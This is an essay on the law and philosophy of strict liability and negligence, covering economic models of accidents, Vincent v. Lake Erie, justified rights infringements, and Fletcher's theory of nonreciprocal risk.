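Posner (2005), in *Guido Calabresi's The Costs of Accidents*, praised Calabresi's framework but rejected his verdict that the fault system was absurd. He thought Calabresi had condemned negligence liability without studying how it worked. Calabresi had said that replacing fault with automatic compensation for injured workers made an enormous difference to the number of workplace accidents. Posner replied that it is unclear whether the change made any systematic difference, and that it may have increased injuries by making workers less careful. He cited research suggesting that negligence liability does reduce accidents, including road accidents. This is evidence that negligence liability is better than no liability, but it is little evidence on whether strict liability would be better than negligence where the victims are strangers.

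A generation earlier, Posner's (1973) comment on early arguments for liability without fault, *Strict Liability*, found no general reason in economic theory to prefer either strict liability or negligence, so long as careless victims could not recover. Shavell's model gives such a reason where victims are strangers and have little control over the risk. Where victims have a lot of control, Posner's conclusion more or less holds.

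### Mistakes, lawyers and insurance

Courts need less information under strict liability because they only have to establish the harm and its cause. Under negligence, they also have to determine how much care was right and how much the injurer took. Shavell shows that when injurers can't predict these findings, they will often take too much care to avoid being found negligent. The company might build the wall if it thought a judge might wrongly expect it.

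Mistakes about causation do more damage under strict liability than under negligence. If a court blames a factory for cancers it did not cause, strict liability may lead the factory to spend too much on controlling pollution, or to close. Under a negligence rule applied accurately, the same mistake only strengthens the factory's reason to take due care, which it would have taken anyway.

Both rules also depend on damages equaling the harm, and courts award far less than that for deaths. If a leak's $10 million of harm consisted entirely of deaths, and courts awarded a tenth of that, a company without an alarm would expect to pay $10,000 a year in damages, so it would not spend $40,000 on the alarm under either rule.

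Litigation is expensive too. *Liability for Accidents* reports estimates that lawyers, courts and the litigants' own time cost a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim. Strict liability leads to more claims, but each is cheaper because nobody has to prove fault, and Shavell doesn't find either rule clearly cheaper overall. Still, litigation can cost more than controlling activity saves. A tank that earns $120,000 and does $50,000 of expected harm stays open under either rule. Strict liability only moves $50,000 a year to the villagers, which uses up another $50,000 in litigation costs at a dollar per dollar received. Closing an unprofitable tank of the original kind saves $20,000, so the litigation costs from one profitable tank exceed the savings from closing two unprofitable ones.

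Victims can also sue too little. In Shavell's example, an injurer is certain to cause a loss of 100 but could spend 1 to cut the chance to 1%. If suing costs the victim 200, the victim doesn't sue, the injurer spends nothing, and the loss always happens. A credible threat to sue would have cut the total expected cost from 100 to 4. Outsiders who each lose a small amount are often in this position, and strict liability doesn't help them unless someone pays for the lawsuit or they can sue together.

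Another argument for payment is that it spreads losses. A $10 million loss that would ruin a family is a minor expense for a large company and its customers. But people can also insure themselves, and according to *Liability for Accidents*, the need to spread risk no longer favours either rule once everybody can buy insurance at a fair price. Damages are also a clumsy form of insurance. Zanitelli (2010), in *Strict Liability and the Fair Level of Damages*, lists the usual complaints: high administrative costs, premiums that can't reflect each victim's own risk, and victims who take less care because they expect compensation. He notes that some economists still defend liability as a way of spreading losses.

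Posner goes further and denies that a victim's uncompensated loss is a cost in its own right. He argues that the only real cost is the overhead on the insurance the victim should have bought. He objects that Calabresi gave no evidence that people buy too little insurance, and points to disability benefits and free hospital care. The argument may satisfy an insured villager, but it is less persuasive for one who couldn't afford insurance. The same $1,000 means much more to a poor household than to a shareholder, so a calculation that ignores this will understate the harm of leaving the loss with the victim.

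### Companies that cannot pay

So far we have assumed that the company can pay for whatever harm it does. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) studies injurers who can't, known to lawyers as "judgment proof". Someone who can lose only what he owns has too little reason to prevent a larger loss.

In the tank example, a leak does $10 million of harm. A company with $2 million can't pay more than that, so without the alarm it expects to pay $20,000 a year. Under strict liability, the alarm would halve that, saving $10,000 at a cost of $40,000, so the company doesn't install it. Under negligence, the alarm would remove the company's liability altogether, but this saves only $20,000, so the company still doesn't install it. The results for three sizes of company are as follows, assuming that the company has no insurance and creates no public benefit.

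| Company's assets | Under negligence | Under strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| **$2 million** | Runs the tank without the alarm | Runs the tank without the alarm |
| **$6 million** | Runs the tank with the alarm | Runs the tank without the alarm |
| **$10 million** | Runs the tank with the alarm | Closes the tank |

In the middle row, strict liability makes the villagers less safe. The alarm is worth $60,000 a year to the company under negligence, because a careful company escapes liability entirely, but only $30,000 under strict liability. Strict liability does better only when the company can afford to pay for most of the harm.

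Governments can require companies to hold a minimum amount of money or to buy liability insurance before they start. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that either requirement may keep out people with little money whose activities would have been worthwhile, and that insurance improves incentives if insurers can see how careful their customers are. An insurer that can check for an alarm would charge about $100,000 a year without one and $50,000 with one, so even a tiny company would face the full cost of its tank. If the insurer can't check, the premium is the same either way, and the company has less reason to install the alarm than it had without insurance. Neither requirement helps with uninsurable harm, which is either too large for any injurer or insurer to pay for or leaves nobody to be paid.

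### Whether fairness should count

All these arguments judge payment by its effects. Many people would say that they leave out the main point, which is that the company hurt the villagers and ought to make it up to them. Kaplow and Shavell (2001), in *Fairness versus Welfare*, reply that legal rules should depend only on how they affect people's welfare, and that ideas of fairness such as corrective justice (roughly, that wrongdoers should repair the losses they cause) should carry no weight of their own. They make an exception for the distribution of income, and Kaplow and Shavell (2003), in *Fairness Versus Welfare*, extend that exception to many purely distributive principles. So they could favour paying the villagers because the villagers are poor, but not simply because the company hurt them.

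Their central argument is that any other view will sometimes recommend making everybody worse off. In a hypothetical village, every household keeps a small tank and endangers its neighbours exactly as much as they endanger it. Everyone takes due care, and each household's expected loss is $500 a year. Under negligence, each household bears its own loss. Under strict liability, each pays $500 to its neighbours, receives the same from them, and spends perhaps another $500 on lawyers. If the households would keep their tanks under either rule, strict liability makes each of them $500 a year poorer. Anyone who thinks fairness requires careful injurers to pay has to recommend a rule here that every household would vote against.

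The general version of the argument starts with two outcomes that a principle of fairness ranks differently, even though each person is equally well off in both. If the less fair outcome is made slightly better for everyone, everyone will prefer it, but the principle will still rank the other one higher if the improvement is small enough. Any principle of fairness with weight of its own will therefore, in some cases, conflict with what everyone prefers.

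The best reply is that the argument doesn't describe the situation of outsiders. Every household in the imaginary village is both injurer and victim, so a rule can be better for all of them, but the villagers beside the company's tank are only ever victims. Strict liability is better for them and worse for the company's owners, so there is no unanimous preference for fairness to override. Someone could accept any rule that everyone prefers and still rely on fairness to choose between rules that help some people at others' expense. To exclude fairness there, Kaplow and Shavell need the further premise that a gain to the owners can make up for a loss to the villagers, which is what the two sides disagree about.

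They can answer that this position is unstable. The principle would count fully if one household in a thousand stood to lose a dollar, but not at all if that household stood to gain one. This is awkward, but people do treat agreement as making that kind of difference. A boxing match is a sport if both fighters agree to it and an assault if one doesn't. Shavell himself was less sure in 1980, when he wrote in *Strict Liability Versus Negligence* that moral notions seemed to a large extent to have a life of their own.

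### Payment as a tool

If efficiency is all that counts, the villagers have no claim to compensation in their own right. They should receive it only if it improves the company's decisions or spreads the loss more cheaply than insurance would. Oddly, strict liability then does the most good where it closes the tank, in which case nobody is hurt and nobody receives anything. Where the tank is profitable enough to stay open, the company pays, but the payments don't change what it does.

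An economist can still defend the payments because courts can't tell in advance which tanks are worth having. A rule that charges every company for the harm it causes leaves that decision to the companies, which know their own profits. This defence depends on the effects of the rule as a whole, not on how badly a villager was hurt. It would fail if lawyers cost too much, if the company's assets were too small to cover the harm, or if a regulator could do the job more cheaply.

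It also does not follow that the money should go to the villager. Calabresi suggested replacing some damages with "tort fines", and Posner objected that if victims did not receive the money, the government would have to take over enforcement from them and their lawyers. On that reasoning, damages reward the villager for bringing the case.

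## Justified acts that still leave a debt

Most people would say the company owes the villager beside the tank something because it hurt him, even if nobody at the company did anything wrong. Lawyers and philosophers who defend this view often begin with the example of a ship that damaged a dock.

### The ship and the dock

On 27 November 1905 the steamship *Reynolds* was unloading cargo at a dock in Duluth, Minnesota, when a storm blew up from the northeast. By the time the crew finished, at about ten that night, the wind had reached fifty miles an hour and was still rising. They signalled for a tug, but none could come. The ship would have drifted away if they had cast off, so they kept it tied up and replaced any line that broke or chafed, sometimes with a thicker one. The storm lasted until the morning of the 29th, and the waves kept lifting the ship and throwing it against the dock.

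The dock's owners sued for $1,200, alleging negligence, and a jury awarded them $500. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.*, the Supreme Court of Minnesota (1910) rejected the allegation but upheld the award. The judges found that the mooring was usual and safe, that the storm was worse than anyone could reasonably have expected, and that the crew had shown good judgment in staying moored. A witness who had not been in Duluth that night thought the crew could have hauled the ship into a slip, at worst grounding it on a soft mudbank, but the court did not expect them to try every experiment that someone might later suggest. The shipping company had to pay because its crew had saved the ship by deliberately holding it where it would damage the dock.

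The judges compared the company to a starving man, who may take the food he needs but should pay for it when he can. They added that if the crew had tied up the ship with a valuable cable they found on the dock, nobody would doubt that the cable's owner could recover its value. They also discussed *Ploof v. Putnam*, a Vermont case in which a vessel tied up at a private dock in bad weather without permission. The dock owner's employee cast it off, and the dock owner had to pay for the damage to the vessel. So a dock owner may not turn a ship away in such an emergency, but the Minnesota judges thought he could recover the cost of any damage it did to the dock by staying.

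Justice Lewis dissented, joined by one colleague. He regarded the damage as an unavoidable accident. As he read the majority, the company would have owed nothing if the crew had used the stronger lines from the start, and he did not see why replacing weaker lines during the storm should change that. He also argued that anyone who builds a dock and contracts to moor ships there accepts the risk that a storm will trap one. That argument has some force because the dock's owners were doing business with the ship, but the company could not have used it against a stranger.

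### From the dock to a general argument

The philosopher Feinberg (1977), in *Voluntary Euthanasia and the Inalienable Right to Life*, describes a simpler case. A backpacker caught in a mountain blizzard finds a cabin locked and boarded up for the winter. He smashes a window and shelters there for three days, eating the owner's food and burning the furniture to keep warm. Feinberg thinks the backpacker is justified in doing all this, and that almost everyone would agree he owes the owner for the window, the food and the furniture.

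Feinberg borrows a distinction from the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson. To infringe a right is to act against it, and to violate a right is to infringe it wrongly. The backpacker infringes the owner's right but does not violate it, because his act was permissible all things considered. His act is a justified infringement, and it still leaves him with a debt to the owner.

If the release from the glue factory was also a justified infringement, the company owes its sick neighbour even though it passed the cost-benefit test. The argument has five steps:

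1. The company was permitted to run the factory.
2. When the fume made the neighbour ill, the company crossed one of his rights.
3. The reasons for permitting the factory did not cancel that right.
4. Anyone who crosses a right that still stands owes its holder for the loss.
5. So the company owes the neighbour for his loss.

People who discuss the cabin often leave out the fourth step, and much of the recent disagreement is about whether it is true.

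### Whether the factory had a good enough reason

The backpacker would have died without the cabin, and he used up some of its owner's food and furniture. According to Chapman's *Introduction* to a collection on compensatory justice, the philosopher Loren Lomasky allows people to infringe rights to avoid death or a "catastrophic moral horror". The glue company was saving 3 units a year on a filter. If only a disaster can justify infringing a right, the company had no justification and owes damages as an ordinary wrongdoer.

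*Vincent* suggests a lower threshold, since the court justified the crew's conduct by the value of the ship and not by any danger to life. But a ship and a dock are both property with a market price, and the dock's owners could use compensation to rebuild it. It is a further step to say that the company may put its neighbour's health at risk because a better filter costs more than the expected harm it would prevent. Someone who accepts that step needs the cost-benefit test or some other argument to defend it, because neither the ship case nor the cabin case supports it.

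### Whether the right survives

Some philosophers deny that the backpacker infringed any right. Shafer-Landau reasons that if he was permitted to enter, the owner's right must have contained an exception for certain emergencies. Feinberg argues that most of us do not understand such rights this way. We would expect the backpacker to thank the owner, regret the damage and pay for it. If the backpacker had infringed no right, any payment would be charity or sympathy, and the owner could not demand it. Feinberg also points out that nobody has written out all the exceptions to a right, and he thinks the list would fill a book.

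The first of these replies rests on the assumption that only a right the backpacker crossed could explain the payment. But anyone who believes rights have built-in exceptions can build in the payment too. The owner would then have a right that nobody use the cabin in an emergency without paying for what they use, and a backpacker who pays would cross no right. The owner gets his money on either account, so the disagreement makes little difference to who bears the loss. It matters more to whether the person who pays has anything else to answer for.

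An emergency may also suspend one right and leave another in place. Keating (2025), in *Reasonableness and Risk*, an article replying to critics of his book of the same name, assumes that the storm in Duluth suspended the dock owners' right to keep the ship away but not their ownership of the dock. That would explain why they could not cast the ship off but could charge the ship's owners for the damage.

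### Whether crossing a right creates a debt

American law generally does not compensate people when it justifiably overrides their rights. *On the Rightful Deprivation of Rights* points out that landowners receive compensation when the government takes their land for the public good, but the law rarely compensates people whose rights to due process or the free exercise of religion give way to a strong public interest. A defender of the fourth step could answer that it concerns only measurable losses, such as a broken window or a stroke. That narrower claim fits the law better, but it makes the loss as important as the right.

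Spafford (2025), in *Rights Infringement, Compensation, and Luck Egalitarianism*, attacks the narrower claim too. In one case, a computer glitch sends a man an email that seems to come from an acquaintance and gives him permission to do something. He does it, and the acquaintance, who never gave permission, suffers a large loss. The man has infringed the acquaintance's right, but he had every reason to think he hadn't, and Spafford considers it unfair to make him bear the whole loss. The philosopher Renée Jorgensen agrees that this looks troubling but thinks it would be even less fair to leave the loss with the acquaintance, who did nothing to cause it. Spafford instead has the two split the loss equally. If there were more people, all of them would share it.

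His reason comes from luck egalitarianism, the view that inequalities are unjust unless they correspond to certain choices by the people who end up worse off. Spafford counts a choice against someone only if they had reason to expect it to leave less for everyone in total than another choice would. A company that passes the cost-benefit test has picked the option with the greatest expected total, so it seems to have made no choice that Spafford would count against it. That seems true even of the glue company, which may seem less innocent than the man with the email because it knew that it had a 10% chance of a release each year.

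On this view, the company and the hundred households would share the loss. If everyone started out equally well off and the company counted as one party, each would bear just under 1 unit, and the sick household would get back about 99 of the 100 units it lost. Spafford therefore gives little support to leaving the loss with the victim, since he denies only that the company has a special debt. His solution would need a public fund, because a court cannot collect 1 unit from each of ninety-nine bystanders.

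According to Spafford, Thomson came to accept that some people who cross a right do not owe compensation, including some who cross it blamelessly. He complains that she gave no principled reason for these exceptions.

### Crossing a right or gaining at someone's expense

The company's gain was probably not the reason it owed the money, although the Minnesota judges stressed that it had saved its ship at the dock's expense. If the *Reynolds* had broken up after battering the dock all night, the company would have gained nothing, but the crew would have used and damaged the dock in the same way. It is hard to believe that the dock's owners would then have lost their claim. The award was also based on the damage to the dock rather than the value of the ship.

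However, the judges also said that the company would have owed nothing if the damage had been an accident, such as when a storm throws a disabled ship against the dock, or when a ship's lines part without negligence and she drifts into another boat. The damage could be just as great in these cases, and the owner's right to his property would be the same, but nobody would have used another person's property to save their own. So the company seems to have owed a debt because it used the dock, and the loss determined how much it owed.

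The dock held the ship through the storm, but the escape of the fume did the glue company no good, so the company does not use its neighbour as the ship used the dock. The company gains from running the risk. The cheaper filter saves it 3 units a year by exposing all hundred households to that risk, whether or not there is a release. If it had to give up that saving, it would owe each household 0.03 units a year and nothing extra to the household that fell ill.

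Paying the sick household 100 units therefore needs some other basis. Keating gives three reasons for making the shipping company pay. It caused the damage through its own actions, the damage harmed the dock's owners even though nobody was careless, and without payment the company would have sacrificed their interests to its own. The first two reasons also apply to the fume. The third applies less directly, because the company responsible for the fume profits from the danger and not from the neighbour's illness.

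### From a chosen injury to a small risk

The captain knew which dock his ship would damage and must have been nearly certain of the damage. The glue company exposes each household to a 0.1% chance of harm each year and does not know who, if anyone, will be hurt. According to the Minnesota court itself, *Vincent* does not cover accidents of this kind.

But the difference shrinks as the factory keeps running. With a 10% chance each year, there is a 96% chance of at least one release in thirty years. The company is then almost as sure as the captain was that it will hurt someone, and not knowing whom does not seem to remove the debt. The comparison with *Vincent* therefore works much better for large, long-running activities than for occasional risks, such as a driver's single careful trip or the cricket club whose balls very rarely reached the road. It also assumes that the neighbour's right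 is a right not to be harmed, and leaves open whether people have a right against the risk itself. The legal scholar George Fletcher instead reads *Vincent* as a case in which the ship endangered the dock far more than the dock endangered the ship, which makes it easier to apply to accidents.

Justified harm to people, as well as to property, can leave a debt. Feinberg takes from Thomson the example of a villain who drives a tank at someone, with a child tied to the front. The target has an anti-tank gun and nowhere to hide, so he blows up the tank, killing both the villain and the child. If he was justified, he owes nothing to the villain's heirs, but Feinberg thinks he has a strong obligation to the child's parents. However, the death is again certain and chosen, and the killer is saving his own life.

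Bodily injury also makes it harder to say that payment puts things right. A dock can be as good as new after repairs, as Keating observes, but blasting sometimes kills people. Compensation can then only support the victim's dependants and stop the firm from profiting at the victim's expense. If part of the reason for letting the captain stay moored was that the owners could get their dock back, that part does not apply when a neighbour has a stroke.

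### When the victim gains as well

Suppose that the *Reynolds*, while tied up, had shielded the dock from a drifting barge that would have done $2,000 of damage. The ship itself did $500 of damage, so the dock's owners would have come out $1,500 ahead. The philosopher Robert Nozick defined full compensation as whatever leaves a person no worse off than if the act had not occurred. By that definition the company would owe nothing, which seems reasonable when the gain and the loss are to the same dock.

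The definition works less well for people. In *Jules Coleman and Corrective Justice in Tort Law*, Simons discusses a taxi driver who carelessly injures a passenger, making him miss a plane that crashes. The passenger is better off than if the driver had taken care, but few people would excuse the driver. In *Mohr v. Williams* (1905), which Keating discusses, a surgeon had permission to operate on a woman's right ear. Once she was under anaesthetic, he found that her left ear was in a worse state and operated on that instead. His medical judgment was sound, but he had violated her right to decide. In *Compensation as Moral Repair and as Moral Justification for Risks*, Hayenhjelm warns that if benefits could cancel wrongs, people could do as they liked to the very poor so long as they fed and housed them.

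The glue company's neighbours may also benefit from the factory. If the company pays for a road worth 0.3 units a year to each household, each gains three times its expected loss of 0.1 units and is better off ex ante. But a household that falls ill after ten years has gained 3 units from the road and lost 100 from the fume. The road may help show that the company was entitled to run the factory, but it offsets very little of any debt to that household. The same goes for the "general good" that Judge Earl offered the neighbour of the exploding boiler.

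### A duty not to harm, or permission to harm and pay

When a careful company must pay for harm it caused, the reason may be that it had a duty not to cause the harm, or that it was allowed to cause the harm on condition that it paid. Keating takes the second view and says strict liability responds to a "conditional wrong". In his account, the shipping company was justified in damaging the dock, but not in damaging it without repairing it.

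In 2025 the *Journal of European Tort Law* published an exchange on this point between Keating and the legal theorist Diego Papayannis. Papayannis objected that Keating had turned liability into a price, so that the shipping company resembles a diner paying for a meal. He thinks the company had a duty not to harm the dock and that strict liability responds to the breach of such duties, even when nobody could have fulfilled them, which he says is often the case in accident law.

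Keating finds it misleading to tell people that they should have done no harm when they were justified in doing it. His main example is *Boomer v. Atlantic Cement* (1970), in which dust from a New York cement plant damaged its neighbours' land even though the plant had installed the best equipment available. Under New York's existing rule, the court should have ordered the plant to stop, which would have closed it. The judges instead changed the rule and ordered the company to pay damages. Keating argues that they knew how to enforce a duty to do no harm and chose not to impose one.

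That is good evidence about what the judges were willing to order, but a court can refuse to close a plant without conceding that its owners are allowed to pollute. Papayannis also separates reasons for taking a risk from reasons for causing harm. There are good reasons to allow blasting, but none to put a rock through somebody's roof. This distinction fits blasting, where the harm is an accident, better than it fits the cement plant. The dust was a regular result of making cement, so any reason to keep the plant open was a reason to put up with the dust.

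Keating answers the charge that he has made liability a price by saying that prices move resources to their most valuable uses, whereas strict liability holds people responsible for what they have done. Strict liability also demands more than negligence does. This reply is convincing for careless companies. Suppose the company with the chemical tank leaves out the $40,000 alarm and pays the villagers in full for every leak. If liability were a price, the company would have bought its leaks and the villagers could not complain. In Keating's account, the company must take reasonable care as well as repair the harm, so paying does not excuse the missing alarm. But a company that installs the alarm and pays for every leak looks a lot like Papayannis's diner paying for a meal, except that the villagers never agreed to the exchange.

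Simons had already written in 1992 that a society may prefer that an injurer not act, that he act and pay, or that he act and not pay. He calls the second case "conditional fault" and holds that the injurer must give assurance in advance that he can pay. The tank company with assets of $2 million, which could cause $10 million of harm, would therefore be at fault for running the tank even if it never leaked. Economists want companies to hold enough money because it improves their incentives, but on Simons's view a company owes this assurance to the people it endangers.

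The requirement cannot apply to every justified infringement. Nobody would expect the backpacker to freeze because he could not afford a new window, and the starving man in the Minnesota court's example had to pay only when he became able to. But a company that plans to store chemicals for years has time to arrange insurance first, and nobody's life depends on its starting sooner.

### Prices, fines, apologies and compensation

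The same $500 can be a price, a fine or compensation, and an apology may come with money or without it.

| | What it is for | What sets the amount | May the payer do it again? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Price** | Something the seller agrees to give up | What the two sides agree | Yes, if the seller agrees again |
| **Fine** | Breaking a rule | How serious the breach was | No |
| **Apology** | Wronging someone | No amount is necessary | No |
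| **Compensation** | A loss | The size of the loss | Only if the act was justified |

Hayenhjelm separates a loss from a wrong with the example of a stolen bicycle. A new bicycle makes up for the loss but not for the theft, since the owner could have suffered the same loss without a theft. She also imagines a bully who keeps violating someone's rights and pays full compensation each time. He does not show respect for those rights by paying, because he treats the payments as a cost of doing what he wants.

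She distinguishes apologetic compensation, which expresses regret through money, goods or services, from compensation that only makes up for a loss. In her view, apologetic compensation can be enough to right a wrong, though many philosophers think that a wrongdoer must also apologise separately or accept punishment. She reports that the philosopher Gerald Gaus thinks compensation can restore the moral balance only if the infringement was justified. If he is right, the $500 could settle everything between the shipping company and the dock's owners, but the same sum would not be enough from a company that left out the alarm. The backpacker has no reason to apologise for a choice he would rightly make again, though he can still regret the owner's loss.

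In all these cases compensation repairs a loss after the event, but some writers also use the prospect of compensation to justify the act beforehand. Hayenhjelm reconstructs such an argument from Nozick's definition of compensation. On this argument, if someone would be just as content with being harmed and compensated as with not being harmed, they would not mind the harm, so others may cause it and pay. She objects that nobody can be sure in advance that a payment will leave the person equally content. Even someone who knew the person's preferences perfectly would be taking the decision away from them, as if officials cast a voter's ballot for the candidate she seemed to favour before she had finished reading about the other.

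This objection is more serious for the glue company than for the backpacker. The backpacker's need justifies what he does, and the payment only clears the debt, so he does not have to guess what the owner would accept. If the company's reason for exposing its neighbours is partly that it will pay anyone it hurts, it has to assume, on behalf of people it has never asked, that money would make up for a stroke.

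## Risks that run only one way

The dock's owners in *Vincent* may have had a claim because the ship endangered their dock far more than the dock endangered the ship. *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (Fletcher, 1972) turned that comparison into a general account of who should pay after an accident. Fletcher's account would also give the glue company's neighbour a claim, without requiring him to show that the company used him as the ship used the dock.

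Fletcher contrasts two paradigms for deciding accident cases. Under the paradigm of reasonableness, a judge weighs the risk's costs and benefits to the whole community. If the benefits are greater, the injurer had a right to run the risk and the victim recovers nothing. This cost-benefit test decides both whether the conduct was acceptable and who bears the loss.

Under the paradigm of reciprocity, the judge considers only the two parties. Victims may recover for harm from a nonreciprocal risk, one "greater in degree and different in order from" the risks they impose on the injurer. The risk's value to anyone else does not affect the victim's claim.

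Fletcher's underlying principle, adapted from the philosopher John Rawls, is that everyone has a right to as much security from harm as is compatible with the same security for everyone else. People must put up with the background risks they all impose on each other, because each has in effect given up some safety for the freedom to do the same things. If someone suffers harm from a risk above that background, whoever created the risk owes damages. But the victim cannot have the activity stopped, since society may need some people to bear more risk than others. Fletcher describes this as "taxing, but not prohibiting, socially useful activities".

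He sees no point in strict liability where people impose equal risks on each other, because it would only replace the risk of being hurt with the risk of being sued. So he would agree with Kaplow and Shavell about the imaginary village where every household keeps a tank, but not about the company's tank, which endangers villagers who impose no comparable risk in return.

### Water, aircraft, animals and cars

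Fletcher's leading case is *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868); the shared name is a coincidence. The defendants hired contractors to build a reservoir above abandoned mine workings. According to Open Casebook's *Strict Liability and Product Liability*, an old shaft gave way a few days after the reservoir was partly filled, and the water ran through the workings into a neighbour's mine. The contractors had been careless, but because they were independent, the defendants were not legally responsible for their carelessness.

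The mine's operator lost in the first court and won in the next two. Justice Blackburn held that anyone who brings onto his land something likely to do mischief if it escapes must keep it in at his peril. In the House of Lords, Lord Cairns added that the rule applied only to a "non-natural" use of the land. At least two major dams had failed in the years before the case, which may have influenced the judges.

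Fletcher thinks Blackburn's rule covers too much, since water in a pipe and fire in a fireplace also do mischief if they escape. He prefers to read "non-natural" as unusual for the district. The reservoir brought a danger to mining country that the miners had not created and were not used to. If the defendants had built it in textile country, among many other mills and dams, he would expect them to win.

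People on the ground create no danger to the planes overhead, so on Fletcher's account an airline pays for damage on the ground however carefully it flies. Two planes in the same airspace endanger each other equally, so after a mid-air collision only a careless pilot or owner pays. When the American Law Institute was drafting a rule on ground damage in the 1960s, it first proposed strict liability only for abnormal flying, then extended it to all flying a session later. The current Restatement leaves the question open, according to Simons in *The Restatement (Third) of Torts and Traditional Strict Liability*.

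The owner of a tiger is strictly liable for injuries it causes, while the owner of an ordinary dog is not. According to Fletcher, this is because most people have pets, children or friends who create some risk for the neighbours, and these risks offset each other. A dog that its owner knows to be vicious creates more than this shared level of risk, and the owner is strictly liable for its bites. However, about half of American jurisdictions have statutes that make owners strictly liable even for the first bite of a dog that had seemed harmless, so their legislators apparently did not think the risks from neighbours' pets offset each other.

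Motorists expose each other to much the same danger, so a careful driver owes no compensation to another driver injured in a crash between them. A careless driver creates more danger than motorists accept from each other, so Fletcher regards negligence, too, as a kind of nonreciprocal risk.

Comparing the risks that two parties impose on each other seems to excuse carelessness if everyone is careless. *Nonreciprocal Risk Imposition, Unjust Enrichment, and the Foundations of Tort Law* (Hurd, 2003) gives the example of speeding on California freeways, which is so common that the speeders endanger each other equally. The same could happen in the village of tanks. Suppose a $100 alarm on each tank would cut every household's expected loss from $1,000 a year to $500. If nobody installs one, the risks are still equal and nobody owes anything, although every household would be $400 better off if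 they all did. Fletcher's principle entitles people to the most security that everyone can have, but comparing the two parties to an accident ensures only that they are equally secure.

Pedestrians create the opposite difficulty for Fletcher. He says motoring imposes a nonreciprocal risk on them, which implies that even careful drivers should pay the pedestrians they hit. But American law generally requires those pedestrians to prove negligence, so he cannot both explain and defend the law of road accidents.

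### Excuses

Even when a victim has a right to recover, Fletcher asks separately whether it is fair to make the injurer pay. He accepts two excuses, compulsion and unavoidable ignorance. In a 1941 New York case, a taxi driver jumped from his moving cab near pedestrians to escape a gunman. The pedestrians had done nothing to endanger him, and the risk he imposed on them was greater than the one he escaped. The court excused him because nobody could fairly expect him to stay in the cab.

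In another case, a man sounded his horn in thick fog to warn a tug away from the shore. The captain was expecting a signal to guide him in, so he steered towards the sound and ran aground. The court excused the man because he had no way of knowing about the signal. Fletcher also explains a Utah case this way. Blasting so frightened the mother mink on a farm that they killed 230 of their young, and the court said that nobody could have anticipated this.

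If the injurer was justified, he had a right to run the risk, and under the paradigm of reasonableness that defeats the victim's claim. An excuse leaves the victim's right intact but prevents the victim from enforcing it against that injurer. Fletcher suggests that these victims might have priority in a public insurance scheme. He also thinks that if a useful activity could not survive having to pay its victims, the government should subsidise the activity or compensate the victims itself.

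Fletcher thinks American judges lost sight of this distinction after *Brown v. Kendall* (1850), in which a man separating two fighting dogs with a stick hit a bystander in the eye. The Massachusetts court held that the bystander had to prove a lack of ordinary care. Later judges extended that reasoning to people who knowingly took a risk because it was worth taking. They excused streetcar companies whose cars sometimes jumped the tracks and a firm whose floating logs flooded a farmer's crops. Fletcher asks why the lumber industry should prosper at the expense of innocent victims.

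The glue company has no excuse in his sense, because it chose its filter calmly and knew the odds. It has a justification, but the justification doesn't cancel the sick neighbour's claim under the paradigm of reciprocity.

### Abnormally dangerous activities

The American doctrine of strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities comes from *Rylands*. The first Restatement of Torts, in 1938, required that the activity be uncommon and that its danger remain even with the utmost care. The American Law Institute now sets much the same conditions, but asks whether the danger remains with reasonable care. The Alaska Supreme Court quoted the 1938 test in a 1978 judgment published by Justia. Shavell, who would drop the requirement that the activity be uncommon, believes it originated in the first Restatement. One reason for the requirement, according to Fletcher, is that few people take part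 in an uncommon activity, so most of its victims impose no similar risk in return.

Section 519 of the Second Restatement of Torts makes people who carry on abnormally dangerous activities strictly liable. Section 520 lists six factors for identifying these activities, and section 20 of the Third Restatement (2010) reduces the factors to a two-part test. Only some of the six factors concern reciprocity.

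| Factor in the Second Restatement | Connection with reciprocity | Place in the Third Restatement |
|---|---|---|
| **High degree of risk** | Makes it likelier that the risk exceeds what victims impose | Part of the test |
| **Harm likely to be great** | The same | Part of the test |
| **Reasonable care cannot remove the risk** | None; concerns whether negligence would be enough | Part of the test |
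| **Not in common usage** | Close, since few victims do the same thing | Part of the test |
| **Inappropriate to the place** | Close, since the neighbours do not do it | A minor consideration |
| **Danger outweighs value to the community** | None; this is a cost-benefit question | Removed |

The last factor let a court deny compensation because the activity was valuable to other people, and Fletcher objected to this. The Third Restatement dropped that factor and explained the rule on common activities partly in his terms, as one about risks "imposed by the many on each other".

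Social value still affects the result in less obvious ways. One of the official comments says that as an activity becomes common, concerns about whether it is acceptable at all tend to ease. Another passage, on companies that distribute gas or electricity, counts gas mains as common because most homes have a connection, even though only one company in a town may run them and nobody else imposes that danger on it. Simons points out that this makes sense only if what matters is that most people benefit from gas, in which case benefit should be the stated reason.

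The courts also apply the doctrine very narrowly. Simons lists gas pipelines, power lines, underground petrol storage and the transport of dangerous chemicals among the activities that courts have found not to qualify, and in some states only blasting does. In a 1995 case in Open Casebook, a man sued after a bullet from target practice in a gravel pit ricocheted and made him fall from a truck. The Illinois court refused to apply strict liability because shooting normally requires only a high degree of care. The man in the truck was not shooting at anyone, so Fletcher's test would apparently have given him a claim.

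### Describing the risk

To decide whether two risks are reciprocal, a court has to define each risk, which Fletcher acknowledged is hard. The risks of keeping a dog and keeping a cat may offset each other, but he was unsure about driving a car and riding a bicycle, or playing baseball in the street and hunting quail behind one's house. It is also unclear how many people must take part in an activity for its risks to count as reciprocal. If half the farmers in a district spray their crops from the air, the other half still impose no such risk on anyone.

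Suppose each of the hundred households near the glue factory keeps heating oil that could start a fire. Each household's oil exposes the factory to an expected loss of 0.1 units a year, the same as the factory's fume imposes on each household. If a court compares amounts, the risks are equal and the sick neighbour recovers nothing. If only risks of the same kind can offset each other, his fire risk does not offset the factory's poison risk and he recovers 100 units. Fletcher's formula, which requires a risk to be both greater and different, favours comparing amounts, but his remarks about dogs and cats suggest that the kind matters.

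Hurd thinks this difficulty is fatal because she finds no principled way to choose between broad and narrow descriptions of a risk. She imagines one neighbour who keeps an ocelot, a wild cat, and another who hangs heavy safes over the pavement. Ocelots pounce from high places, so both neighbours impose "risks from above", but so do pigeon keepers and golfers.

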